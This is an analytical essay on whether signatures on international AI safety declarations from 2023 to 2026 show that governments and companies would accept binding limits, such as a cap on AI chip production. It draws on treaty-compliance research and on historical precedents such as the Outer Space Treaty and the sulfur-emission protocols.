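Companies also signed the Paris Call, which uses firmer language for them than for governments. Developers *commit* to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Policy makers *recognize* that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. The signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. Governments did agree to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to offer protected channels for whistleblowers, and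 an outsider could check both.

The versions that governments published differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. Somebody in Ottawa probably posted a slightly earlier draft. With a treaty, officials would normally check the texts against each other before anyone signed, because one missing word could change an obligation.

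In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets. That would give companies a stronger reason to sign, but it wouldn't make their signatures more informative, because sincere and insincere companies would both sign if they had to do so to sell in Europe. Market access would work as a signal only if it depended on what companies did after signing, for example if an independent evaluator had to confirm that the shutdown mechanism worked.

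The number of signatories also depends on the subject. Dozens of countries signed a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI at the Paris Peace Forum, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The United Arab Emirates joined that declaration and had signed the September call, but it is not on the first two lists for the Paris Call.

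The UN and Barbados co-hosted the summit that produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Its main request, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), is that governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, separately urged member states to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to press for it.

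A call that no government signs individually gives no information about any one government. The Bridgetown participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip, to give every country a basic level of computing power. A cap on chip output could in principle allow these pools if the parties reserved some of the permitted chips for them. But governments that came to Bridgetown to ask for more computing power might reasonably suspect that a cap would keep them behind.

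### What each signature cost

None of the seven texts involved a reducible cost, because no signatory paid a deposit or anything else it could recover by keeping its word. The table covers the other three kinds of cost.

| Declaration | Sunk cost | Installment cost | Tied hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Travel; hosting, for Britain | None required, though some governments funded institutes | Almost none, since a breach is hard to define |
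| Seoul | Travel; hosting, for South Korea | None required | Slight in theory; nobody punished the missing thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | Travel; hosting, for France | None required | Almost none |
| New Delhi | Travel; hosting, for India | None required | Almost none |
| Call for Control | Possible friction with Washington | None required | Slight, since "explore" is easy to satisfy |
| Paris Call | Possible friction with Washington | Small, for publishing evaluations and running reporting channels | Slight for governments, more for companies |
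| Bridgetown | Travel; hosting, for Barbados | None required | None without individual signatures |

Friction with Washington is the most interesting of these costs because it could separate sincere governments from insincere ones even though it falls equally on any that sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annoying the United States costs any signatory 2. A government that wants limits on AI might value the initiative's progress at 5 and would sign. One that only wants good publicity might value that publicity at 1 and would stay away. If it valued the publicity at 3, both governments would sign.

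It is hard to judge how large this cost was in 2026. Trump rejected international governance of AI the day after the September call came out. But the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting in November, as Stanciuc reported, even though the United States did not sign. A government that sends a cabinet member to a meeting is unlikely to punish others severely for attending. The first signatories in September knew less about how Washington would react than those who joined in late November, so an early signature is probably slightly better evidence of commitment than a late one.

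The checkable duties in the Paris Call are more promising. If the Netherlands has no protected channel for AI whistleblowers by the end of 2027, a journalist can report that, and the government cannot claim that the promise was vague. But the failure would hurt the government only if an organized domestic group cared about it. And a government that fully kept the promise would show only that it was willing to run a reporting channel, not that it would let inspectors count its factories' output.

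### Military AI, the US–China statements and a new organization

A parallel series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), suggests that fewer governments sign when a text touches something they care about more. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more practical "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Reuters, and both the United States and China opted out.

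The New Delhi declaration came out about two weeks after A Coruña. In the same month, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, declined to sign a set of principles for military AI but signed a general statement about trustworthy AI for everyone. Their signatures in New Delhi would be much better evidence of commitment if they had also signed in Spain. The comparison is imperfect, because relations between Washington and its European allies were tense that winter and the American administration had changed since 2024. But nothing similar kept the United States from signing in New Delhi.

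Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries went ahead. Governments that agreed to a cap on chips would face the same dilemma.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi also affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, which agreed on this point. They did not jointly define control or set up any means of checking it. Both countries had strong reasons to keep the decision in human hands anyway, so they gave up very little by making the statement. It was still slightly informative, because two months earlier China had declined to endorse the REAIM blueprint, which contained a similar principle. Presumably Beijing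 valued a bilateral statement with Washington more than joining the blueprint's 61 endorsers.

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. An unwritten agreement ties leaders' hands less than a written one, because nobody can quote it and either side can deny having made it or remember it differently. The two leaders may have learned something about each other from the talks, but everyone else has only Bessent's account of what they said.

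China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, with a headquarters in Shanghai, and the founding agreement followed in July 2026. Unlike the summit declarations, a founding agreement may bind its members under international law. Such agreements typically oblige members to pay contributions, send delegates and respect the organization's privileges and procedures, so a member would bear a small installment cost every year.

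A member would not have to limit its AI development, however. An agreement's depth, as scholars use the word, is how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway, and even a legally binding agreement can have very little depth. A government that wants Chinese investment, training or computing power has good reason to join whatever it thinks about AI risk. Membership may therefore be decent evidence that a government wants to cooperate with China, but it is poor evidence that the government would accept a cap on chips.

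### Which promises companies kept

Governments made such vague promises at Bletchley that it is hard to measure whether they kept them. Companies have made more specific promises, and researchers have scored how well companies kept some of them. In July 2023 seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and label AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the 16th in 2024.

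Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Because these scores rely on public disclosure, they will underrate companies that protect their weights well, which have reason not to publish the details. For other commitments the scores may be too high, since a company can publish an impressive policy and neglect it. The study also has no comparison group. OpenAI might have published its safety tests without any promise to the White House, in which case its 83% would reflect what it wanted to do rather than the effect of the promise. The scores do show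 that companies that had made the same promises behaved very differently afterwards, so knowing only that a company had signed in 2023 would not have told an observer whether it would score high or low.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what thresholds those risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind in 2025. All 12 had made the Seoul commitments, and they accounted for about 60% of the signatories.

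Governments at the same summit promised to bring shared thresholds to France and arrived without them. The companies may have done better partly because each could write its framework alone, while shared thresholds needed agreement among 27 governments. The companies also gave up less than it seems, since each chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. A published framework is good evidence that a company could write one, but weaker evidence that it would cancel a profitable model.

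Critics have tried at least once to impose an audience cost. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honoring. The letter shows that a specific promise, unlike one to "work together," gives critics something to hold a company to. But it came five months after the release and carried no penalty beyond embarrassment.

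In September 2026 the White House called an AI accord "morally binding", a phrase that fairly describes all these commitments. People who accept a moral duty may feel strongly bound by it, but no court can enforce it and outsiders cannot see how strongly they feel it. The label therefore gives observers no better idea of whether the signatories will comply, unless signatories would lose customers, contracts or reputation by breaking the accord. The accord is less than three months old, so there is not yet enough of a record to judge compliance.

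Google and Meta had both made the White House and Seoul commitments, but neither had signed the Paris Call by 10 November 2026, when the list was still open. They may have found the shutdown promise too demanding, had lawyers still reading the text, or had little wish to appear at a French event.

### Critics and defenders

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported. Aguirre made a fuller version of the same complaint after the September call, welcoming the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination and then listing rules that every country should enforce immediately. Under these rules, companies would need a license before developing or releasing a powerful system. They would be liable for harm, and their executives would be criminally liable if the harm was significant. Governments would halt work on the most dangerous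 capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build better AI systems), and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

These demands are open to dispute as policy, because a country that adopted them alone might lose its AI companies to a neighbor. That danger is also much of the reason they are far better signals than any of the declarations. A government that did not care about AI risk would be reluctant to license and prosecute its own industry, so taking those steps would be evidence that it cared. Aguirre and Macron both want access to markets to depend on safety, though Macron would ask companies to agree to principles and Aguirre would ask them to meet requirements.

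Defenders of the declarations mostly make a different claim, about coordination. Guterres argued in Bridgetown that countries need a common foundation, with shared approaches to testing and basic transparency, and noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argues that the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded the September call.

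These defences can hold even if a declaration's signatures reveal nothing about who would accept a binding limit. A declaration can still teach officials a common vocabulary, help testing bodies compare results and bring in countries that nobody had consulted. The evidence that declarations lead to stronger commitments is weak. The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments and the September call, and the Bridgetown participants backed an initiative on human control, but so far these declarations have mostly been followed by more declarations. The thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul would have been the clearest progress from words to something measurable, but they are still missing.

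### The states that make the chips

Of the states at the chokepoints of the AI chip supply chain, only the Netherlands signed both autumn calls at or near their launch. Japan was missing from the September call but had joined the Paris Call by 10 November. The United States and China signed neither. South Korea, which hosted the 2024 summit, appears on neither the 21 September list nor the 10 November one, but it may have joined since, because both lists stayed open and Macron counted 18 leaders without naming them. Taiwan is also on neither list, but it would have been missing whether its government favored or opposed limits on AI, so its absence is no evidence of its willingness to accept them. Few governments recognize Taiwan as a state, it has no seat at the UN, and hosts who want China to attend do not invite it to summits of heads of government.

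## Why endorsing a principle does not show acceptance of a production limit

If the United States, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands had all signed both of the autumn 2026 calls, their signatures would have shown that they shared an aim, but not whether any of them would limit its chip industry's output. A production limit sets a number, causes somebody to lose money and usually adds a legal duty. A government can support the aim and still object to the number, the losses and the legal duty.

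### Legal form, precision and depth

An agreement can be binding, specific or demanding without being the other two. Its legal form determines whether international law obliges the parties to comply. Its precision is how exactly the text states what they must do. Its depth is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Depth is the subject of *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996).

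| Agreement | Binding | Precise | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to produce AI chips "responsibly" | Yes | No | No |
| Treaty capping output at twice what the factories can make | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint statement promising to hold output 20% below plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty capping output 20% below plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Legal scholars sometimes leave out depth, meaning how much an agreement changes what states do. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues split legalization into obligation, precision and delegation (how far governments let a third party such as a court interpret and apply the rules). A treaty capping output at twice what the factories can make could score highly on all three without changing what anyone produces.

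Governments have good reasons to choose an informal text even for serious matters. Lipson (1991) argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that treaties make promises more credible by staking a country's reputation on them. With an informal agreement, a government can avoid such a visible pledge, bypass ratification, reach a deal quickly and quietly, and change or abandon it later. The United States and the Soviet Union resolved the Cuban missile crisis through an informal agreement.

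American practice has moved far in this direction. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, collected more than 3,000 non-binding agreements that US officials had made over about three decades. Meanwhile, the number of treaties presidents sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year under Clinton to 12 under George W. Bush and 5 under Obama. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, he said that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

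The non-binding form is therefore only weak evidence that a government is unwilling to be bound. About 20% of the formal non-binding agreements in the collection include commitments on inspections, but none of the AI summit declarations do.

Legal form matters more when one side has to give something up before it knows what the other will do. Bradley and colleagues observe that many non-binding agreements involve little risk, because neither side invests much and each can stop cooperating if the other does. A chip cap is riskier because a company that cancels a factory cannot recover the lost years if a rival turns out to have cheated.

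In the talks that led to a 2003 weapons reduction agreement, President Bush proposed a non-binding text, but President Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to make sure that the United States was firmly committed. Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, also lists signaling among the reasons negotiators may prefer a binding text. A government that expected real losses under a chip cap should want its rivals bound too, so one that prefers an informal cap may expect little restraint from anyone.

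### What a high rate of compliance can hide

By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school had found that states generally keep their treaties and that the threat of punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond a state's control. If the same held for AI chips, diplomats could make a production cap work with clear drafting, technical help and published data, and moving from a principle to a limit would be fairly easy.

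Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

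A chip treaty's compliance rate could easily mislead in the same way. If 105 states agreed to a production cap but only five of them made AI chips, two of those five could cheat and the compliance rate would still be 98%.

To measure an agreement's depth, an observer has to estimate what a state would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when the states signed or the trend in the years before. For chips, these baselines can give very different answers. If a country's chipmakers produce 8 million AI chips this year and plan to produce 10 million next year, a cap of 8 million leaves current output unchanged but cuts planned output by 20%.

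Planned output is the better baseline for a growing industry. But companies write the plans, and a company that expects a treaty can announce a bigger expansion. If equipment shortages would have held output to 8.4 million anyway, the cap actually cuts output by about 5%.

Arms control offers a precedent for precise limits that leave room for most of what the parties mean to build. The interim agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at existing levels, when the United States was building none. SALT II required significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but it also let each side increase its number of missiles with multiple warheads by 40% by 1985, and its total number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

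Downs and colleagues use a model of trade to explain why governments might settle for shallow agreements. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each would gain by cheating while the other complied, so the agreement holds only if the other country can restore high tariffs for long enough to cancel that gain. With the payoffs in their example and an interest rate of 5%, a 5% cut needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than 37.19%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement as the cuts get larger.

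The percentages apply only to that example, but the same relation probably holds for chips. A tighter cap makes chips scarcer and raises the price a cheat could charge for extra ones.

Trade history fits the prediction. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used sanctions only once, partly because either party to a dispute could veto them. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the Uruguay Round, they also set strict time limits for disputes in the new World Trade Organization and made approval of retaliation almost automatic.

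Arms control is harder for the theory to explain, since the treaties on intermediate-range missiles and strategic weapons made deep cuts without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but argue that these two look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that later disappeared. That argument fits the 1991 strategic weapons treaty better than the 1987 missile treaty, which the superpowers signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Deep cooperation without much enforcement is therefore possible, though it may need unusual political circumstances.

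### Screening and constraining

A treaty can have high compliance because it constrains its members, changing what they do, or because it screens them, so that only states that would have complied anyway join. An observer needs evidence other than the compliance rate to tell these apart.

The best-known attempt, *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000), studied Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts the article promises, among other things, to make foreign currency available when payments for imports or interest fall due. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF neither rewards nor punishes the choice directly.

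IMF members were slow to accept the article. Simmons estimated that a country had about a 25% chance of accepting it in its first five years of membership and a 50% chance within 31 years. She argued that acceptance signals a government's intentions to investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere if it breaks its word. She estimated that members that had accepted it were up to 27% less likely than others to restrict payments.

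von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined the same data, which cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. A raw comparison makes the treaty look very powerful: signatories restricted payments in 26% of the years observed and non-signatories in 76%. But most of the change came before anyone signed. Among countries that eventually accepted the article, the share restricting payments fell from 70% to 31% in about the last four years before they did so. After controlling for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish the behavior of countries in those four years from that of countries that had already signed.

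The IMF's practice helps explain this pattern, because its staff generally urged members to remove their restrictions before signing. Von Stein also suspected that some governments were more committed to open markets, which no dataset records directly. Her statistical model estimates the correlation between the unmeasured factors that lead a country to sign and those that lead it to restrict payments. For signatories it was −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1, so factors that made countries more likely to sign also tended to make them less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment did little by itself to constrain governments.

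Governments may have removed their restrictions early because they planned to sign and wanted a clean record, in which case the treaty influenced them before they joined. Von Stein answers that restrictions became somewhat more common again a couple of years after signing, which would have spoiled such a record. She also found that countries that eventually signed were less restrictive than those that never did, even long before they signed. These points weaken the objection but don't refute it, since a government can want a good reputation for only a few years.

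Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that selection bias is a problem but dispute von Stein's conclusions. They argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect on behavior. They also object that her method rests on strong statistical assumptions, and maintain that selection bias accounts for little of the difference between the two studies. Both sides agree that the countries that signed were not a random sample, but they still dispute how much Article VIII constrained them.

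If governments sign only what they already intended to do, a signature on a demanding treaty is strong evidence that a government was already willing to comply, but poor evidence that treaties change anything. To predict who would accept a chip cap, an observer should then look at what governments did in the years before they signed. A country that had already held its factories to 8 million chips would have shown its willingness whether or not it signed a cap at that level. A vague declaration on AI risk is less useful than Article VIII both for identifying willing governments and for changing what governments do, because reluctant governments can sign it too and it requires nothing definite of them afterwards.

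Screening would also weaken a chip cap more than it weakens the IMF's rules. A country that lets its residents buy foreign currency helps its trading partners even if its neighbors don't allow this. But if the only producers that accept a chip cap are those with no plans to expand, the others can sell more chips to customers still waiting for them, and total output may hardly fall.

### From a shared aim to an enforced ceiling

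A government takes several steps to move from endorsing a principle to accepting an enforced limit, and different people bear the burden of each step. The last two columns of the table use invented numbers to illustrate how much an observer would learn about the government's willingness to accept a limit.

| Step | What the government accepts | Who pays | Governments accepting, out of 100 | Share of them that would accept a ceiling |
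|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | AI should be safe and under human control | Almost nobody | 95 | 11% |
| Reporting | Companies disclose incidents or chip output | Companies, and taxpayers who fund an agency | 70 | 14% |
| Outside evaluation | Independent experts test models | AI developers, through delay and disclosure | 45 | 22% |
| Verification | Foreign inspectors check factories | Chipmakers, which risk trade secrets, and the state, which gives up some control | 20 | 50% |
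| Numerical ceiling | Factories stop at an agreed number | Chipmakers, suppliers, customers and the treasury | 10 | 100% |
| Enforcement | Other states may punish a breach | The violator, and whoever loses trade by punishing it | 6 | 100% |

The percentages assume that every government willing to accept one step would also accept all the easier ones. Ten governments would accept a ceiling, which is 11% of the 95 that share the aim and half of the 20 that would admit inspectors. On these numbers, a government that supports outside evaluation is still far more likely to reject a ceiling than accept one.

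The first three steps require little of countries without leading AI developers, just as the September call required little of the Netherlands. A limit on chip production would cost the Dutch more, because factories that make fewer chips order fewer lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Most of the AI declarations of 2023 to 2026 include only the shared aim, while the Paris Call also includes some reporting.

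The assumption behind the table can fail in two ways. A country with no chip industry might accept every step because it would have nothing to inspect or limit, so its support does not show that a producer would agree. A country that makes chips might prefer a ceiling on production to foreign experts in its AI laboratories.

Governments can skip steps too. In the Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in 1923, the main naval powers limited warships by weight but set up no inspections. The treaty allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed nearly 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. According to the research that Downs and colleagues cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those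 it knew about. Verification would have solved only the detection problem, because a government that accepts inspections may still be unwilling to punish the violations inspectors find.

### What a cap 20% below plan would cost

The ceiling itself imposes large costs on very few parties. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the country planning to make 10 million AI chips has one fabricator, which earns $4,000 in revenue per chip, or $40 billion in total. At unchanged prices, a cap of 8 million chips cuts that revenue by $8 billion. The fabricator saves perhaps $2 billion on materials and power, but it has already paid for most of its buildings and machines, so its profit falls by $6 billion.

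The firm that designs the chips may lose more, and it may be in another country. If it sells each finished chip for $30,000, it loses $60 billion in sales and saves the $8 billion it would have paid the fabricator, leaving it $52 billion worse off before counting savings on memory and other parts.

Now suppose that a slower build-up of computing power makes everyone safer, and that this is worth $10 a year to each of 8 billion people. The total benefit is $80 billion, which exceeds the combined loss of $58 billion. But if the fabricator's country has 25 million residents, they receive $250 million of the benefit while their industry loses $6 billion. If the designer's country has 340 million residents, they receive $3.4 billion while their industry loses $52 billion. The cap benefits the world as a whole but leaves the two countries whose consent it needs most worse off. A leader in either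 country could therefore sincerely endorse the aim of safe AI and still refuse the cap.

The other countries gain about $76 billion in this example, so they could in principle compensate the two producers. None of the AI declarations contains such an offer. Compensation would also be hard to negotiate, because each government would prefer that others paid and because the value of avoiding a catastrophe is harder to measure than a fabricator's lost sales.

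However, buyers who want 10 million chips and can get only 8 million will probably bid the price up.

| Rise in price | Fabricator's revenue | Change in its profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $32 billion | −$6 billion |
| 10% | $35.2 billion | −$2.8 billion |
| 25% | $40 billion | +$2 billion |

A price rise of about 19% would cover the fabricator's whole loss. Above that, the cap works like a cartel's quota, and the fabricator gains while its customers and equipment suppliers lose. Its government's consent would then be weaker evidence of concern over AI, since a government that cared only about the industry's profits might sign too. Before treating consent as a costly signal, an observer would need to know how the cap changed prices and who kept the extra revenue. New firms hoping to enter the market would still lose, so they might oppose a cap that the established fabricator quietly favored.

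### Approval at home

A leader who wants a cap also has to get it accepted at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with both foreign governments and domestic groups. A deal is possible only if it falls within each side's win-set, the range of agreements that would gain approval at home. The losses from a cap fall on a few firms that know exactly what they stand to lose, so those firms have more reason to lobby than the many voters who would each gain a little.

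Under the US Senate's two-thirds rule, 34 votes can block a treaty if all 100 members attend. If both senators from 12 states with large chip or data center industries voted no, opponents would need only ten more. The same difficulty arose in climate policy. Bradley and colleagues report that the Obama administration insisted on keeping its emissions target under the Paris climate agreement non-binding, because the United States probably could not have joined otherwise.

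A declaration is evidence only of what a country's leader wants, not of whether the legislature would ratify a production cap. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader wants a cap and a 30% chance that the legislature would ratify one. The chance of a ratified cap is then 18%. If the leader's signature on a declaration raises the 60% to 80%, which would be generous, the chance of ratification rises only to 24%. Bradley and colleagues note that open legislative debate can show treaty partners how broad and intense domestic support is, which an executive's word alone cannot do.

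A leader who plausibly claims that the legislature would reject any cap below 9 million chips may get a cap of 9 million. Foreign governments should therefore treat statements such as "we could never ratify that" with some of the caution they apply to statements of enthusiasm.

### Whether principles change what governments will accept

Defenders of declarations can agree with all of this and reply that a government's willingness to accept a limit can change. After a government endorses a principle, its officials may work out how to apply it, campaigners can quote it, and the next government may accept a limit that the first would have refused. On this view, a signature is an early step in changing a government's intentions, and observers are wrong to read it as a report of current ones.

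Bradley and colleagues give some support for this. An official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division told them that non-binding agreements can be "trust-building exercises". The division tends to use them with countries such as China, India and Russia, where the relationship is less developed, and may later move to a binding agreement.

Simmons found that neighboring countries influence a government's decision to accept Article VIII. When the share of countries in a region that had accepted it rose by ten percentage points, the rate at which the others accepted it rose by about 31%. However, those countries were accepting a binding rule, and Simmons attributes the pattern mainly to competition for business. An AI chipmaker has the opposite incentive, since it gains sales when its neighbors accept a cap and it does not.

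If principles change what governments find acceptable, governments should change their behavior after they sign, and by more than similar governments that did not sign. In the Article VIII data, most of the change came before signing. Non-binding agreements should also tend to grow into binding ones, but in the United States, treaties became rarer as non-binding agreements multiplied. That may reflect the difficulty of getting treaties through the Senate more than any failure of the principles. The antitrust record is also mixed. American officials sought binding agreements early, when they were promoting their own model of competition law abroad, and grew more cautious about them once that model had spread.

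The missing Seoul thresholds are a poor sign, but two or three years may be too little time for a principle to become law. The declarations that took decades to become treaties are the better test of whether a principle can.

For AI, a fair test would compare governments that signed with similar ones that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of signatories requiring factories to report their chip output rose from 10% to 40% by 2029, while the share among comparable non-signatories rose from 5% to 30%. The declaration could then account for about 5 points, the difference between a 30-point rise and a 25-point rise. The New Delhi declaration is nearly useless for this test because the governments that matter most all signed it, leaving no similar non-signatories. The September 2026 call, with only 20 countries on its first list, would allow a better comparison, although those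 governments chose to join and eight of them already had binding rules on AI.

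## Declarations that binding treaties followed

*Pathways to international cooperation* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) argues that governments usually reach strict treaties through "way stations" such as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few states. At the start, governments often don't know how serious a problem is, what other states can or will do about it, or how people at home will react. A modest first agreement lets them limit their commitment while they find out. Abbott and Snidal write that governments can then strengthen cooperation by making the content more demanding, bringing in more participants, or giving the text more legal force.

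A non-binding declaration could help produce a treaty in several ways. Governments might learn from it. From 1989 they ran a voluntary scheme that let countries decide whether to accept imports of certain hazardous chemicals, and officials knew how it worked by the time the 1998 Rotterdam Convention made it binding. A declaration might also give negotiators a figure or a phrase to start from, so they don't have to reopen every question. It might build support at home, as companies begin to prepare for a rule they expect. The list of signatories also shows who is worth inviting to treaty talks.

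A declaration could speed up a treaty by inviting governments that are already willing, without making any government more willing to accept one. It could also have no effect, if governments had already decided on the treaty when they published the declaration. As with the IMF's Article VIII, what happened beforehand helps to distinguish these possibilities. If governments had already banned a product or destroyed their stocks of it, or companies had invested in a substitute, the declaration mostly reflected existing willingness. The declaration may have caused steps that began afterwards, but new evidence or a change of government could also explain them.

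The four declarations in the table all came before binding agreements, so they can show how a declaration turns into a treaty but not how often that happens.

| Declaration | Binding agreement, with the date negotiators settled the text | Time between | Major states outside it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN principles on outer space, December 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, December 1966 | 36 months | China |
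| Pledge to cut sulfur emissions, March 1984 | Helsinki Protocol, July 1985 | 16 months | United States, United Kingdom |
| Helsinki Declaration on CFCs, May 1989 | London changes to the Montreal Protocol, June 1990 | 14 months | China, India |
| Ottawa Declaration on landmines, October 1996 | Mine Ban Treaty, September 1997 | 11 months | United States, Russia, China, India |

### Outer space

On 13 December 1963, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles on the exploration and use of outer space. The member states agreed that every state is free to explore space, that no state may claim the Moon or any other part of space as territory, and that each state is responsible for what its nationals, including private companies, do there. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and took effect that October, repeats most of these principles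 in nearly the same words.

UN members voted on the declaration rather than signing it. Any member could vote for it without giving anything up, and most had no prospect of reaching space, so an observer would have learned little about them from their votes. Only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites at the time. Both told the UN that they intended to respect the principles, and those statements were more informative than the other members' votes.

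The two superpowers had already made small sacrifices. In August 1963 they and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water. The United States had exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometers above the Pacific only a year earlier, so it was giving up a kind of test it had actually conducted. In October both superpowers also supported a General Assembly resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

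The 1967 treaty made the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit binding, and this ban is the closest the treaty comes to an arms limit. But it required little sacrifice, because a missile on the ground was cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than an orbiting bomb. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was testing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. American officials decided that the tests did not break the treaty.

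China was the main country that did not join at first, and it was poorly placed to do so. The government in Beijing launched its first satellite in 1970, had no seat at the UN until 1971, and joined the treaty in 1983.

The declaration probably saved the negotiators time by giving them an agreed text to start from. It seems unlikely to have caused the superpowers' willingness, because they had expressed it before the vote and were giving up little. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, governments mainly changed the legal force of the principles and left their content alone. They did so before anyone could build a base on the Moon or mine an asteroid, when no company stood to lose money. A cap on AI chips, by contrast, would come after the industry had grown large.

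### Sulfur emissions

In March 1984, ministers from Canada and nine European countries met in Ottawa and agreed to cut their emissions of sulfur dioxide, a major cause of acid rain, by at least 30% before 1993. The nine were Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany. According to Time's *The 30% Club*, they hoped to press other nations, mainly the United States, to adopt similar controls. Their pledge set a numerical target and a deadline, which the AI summit declarations have mostly lacked.

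Three months later, a conference in Munich asked the parties to an existing convention on air pollution to negotiate a specific agreement as a matter of the highest priority. They agreed on it in Helsinki in July 1985. The binding clause, which InforMEA reproduces, has the same 30% target and 1993 deadline as the pledge, with 1980 as the base year. Hansard (1985), the official record of the British Parliament, lists 21 signatories, including all ten countries that had made the pledge.

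Those ten countries seem to have pledged mostly what they had already decided to do. Several suffered badly from acid rain and had reason to act at home. West Germany, where about a third of the forests were slowly dying, had already issued strict rules for large power stations in 1983. France was replacing oil and coal plants with nuclear ones for reasons that had little to do with forests. The protocol's preamble notes that a number of countries had already decided on cuts of at least 30% (ISPRA, 1985).

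The pledge may have mattered more to the eleven countries that joined later, among them the Soviet Union, Italy and Czechoslovakia. They accepted a 30% cut that ten other governments had picked. Applying the same round figure to every country was a political choice, since lakes and forests differ in how much acid they can absorb. This is good evidence that a declaration can supply a reference point. The protocol also let a country cut either its total emissions or the amount that crossed its borders. A country as large as the Soviet Union could meet the second option by reducing pollution near its western border, so signing may have required less of it than the 30% figure implies.

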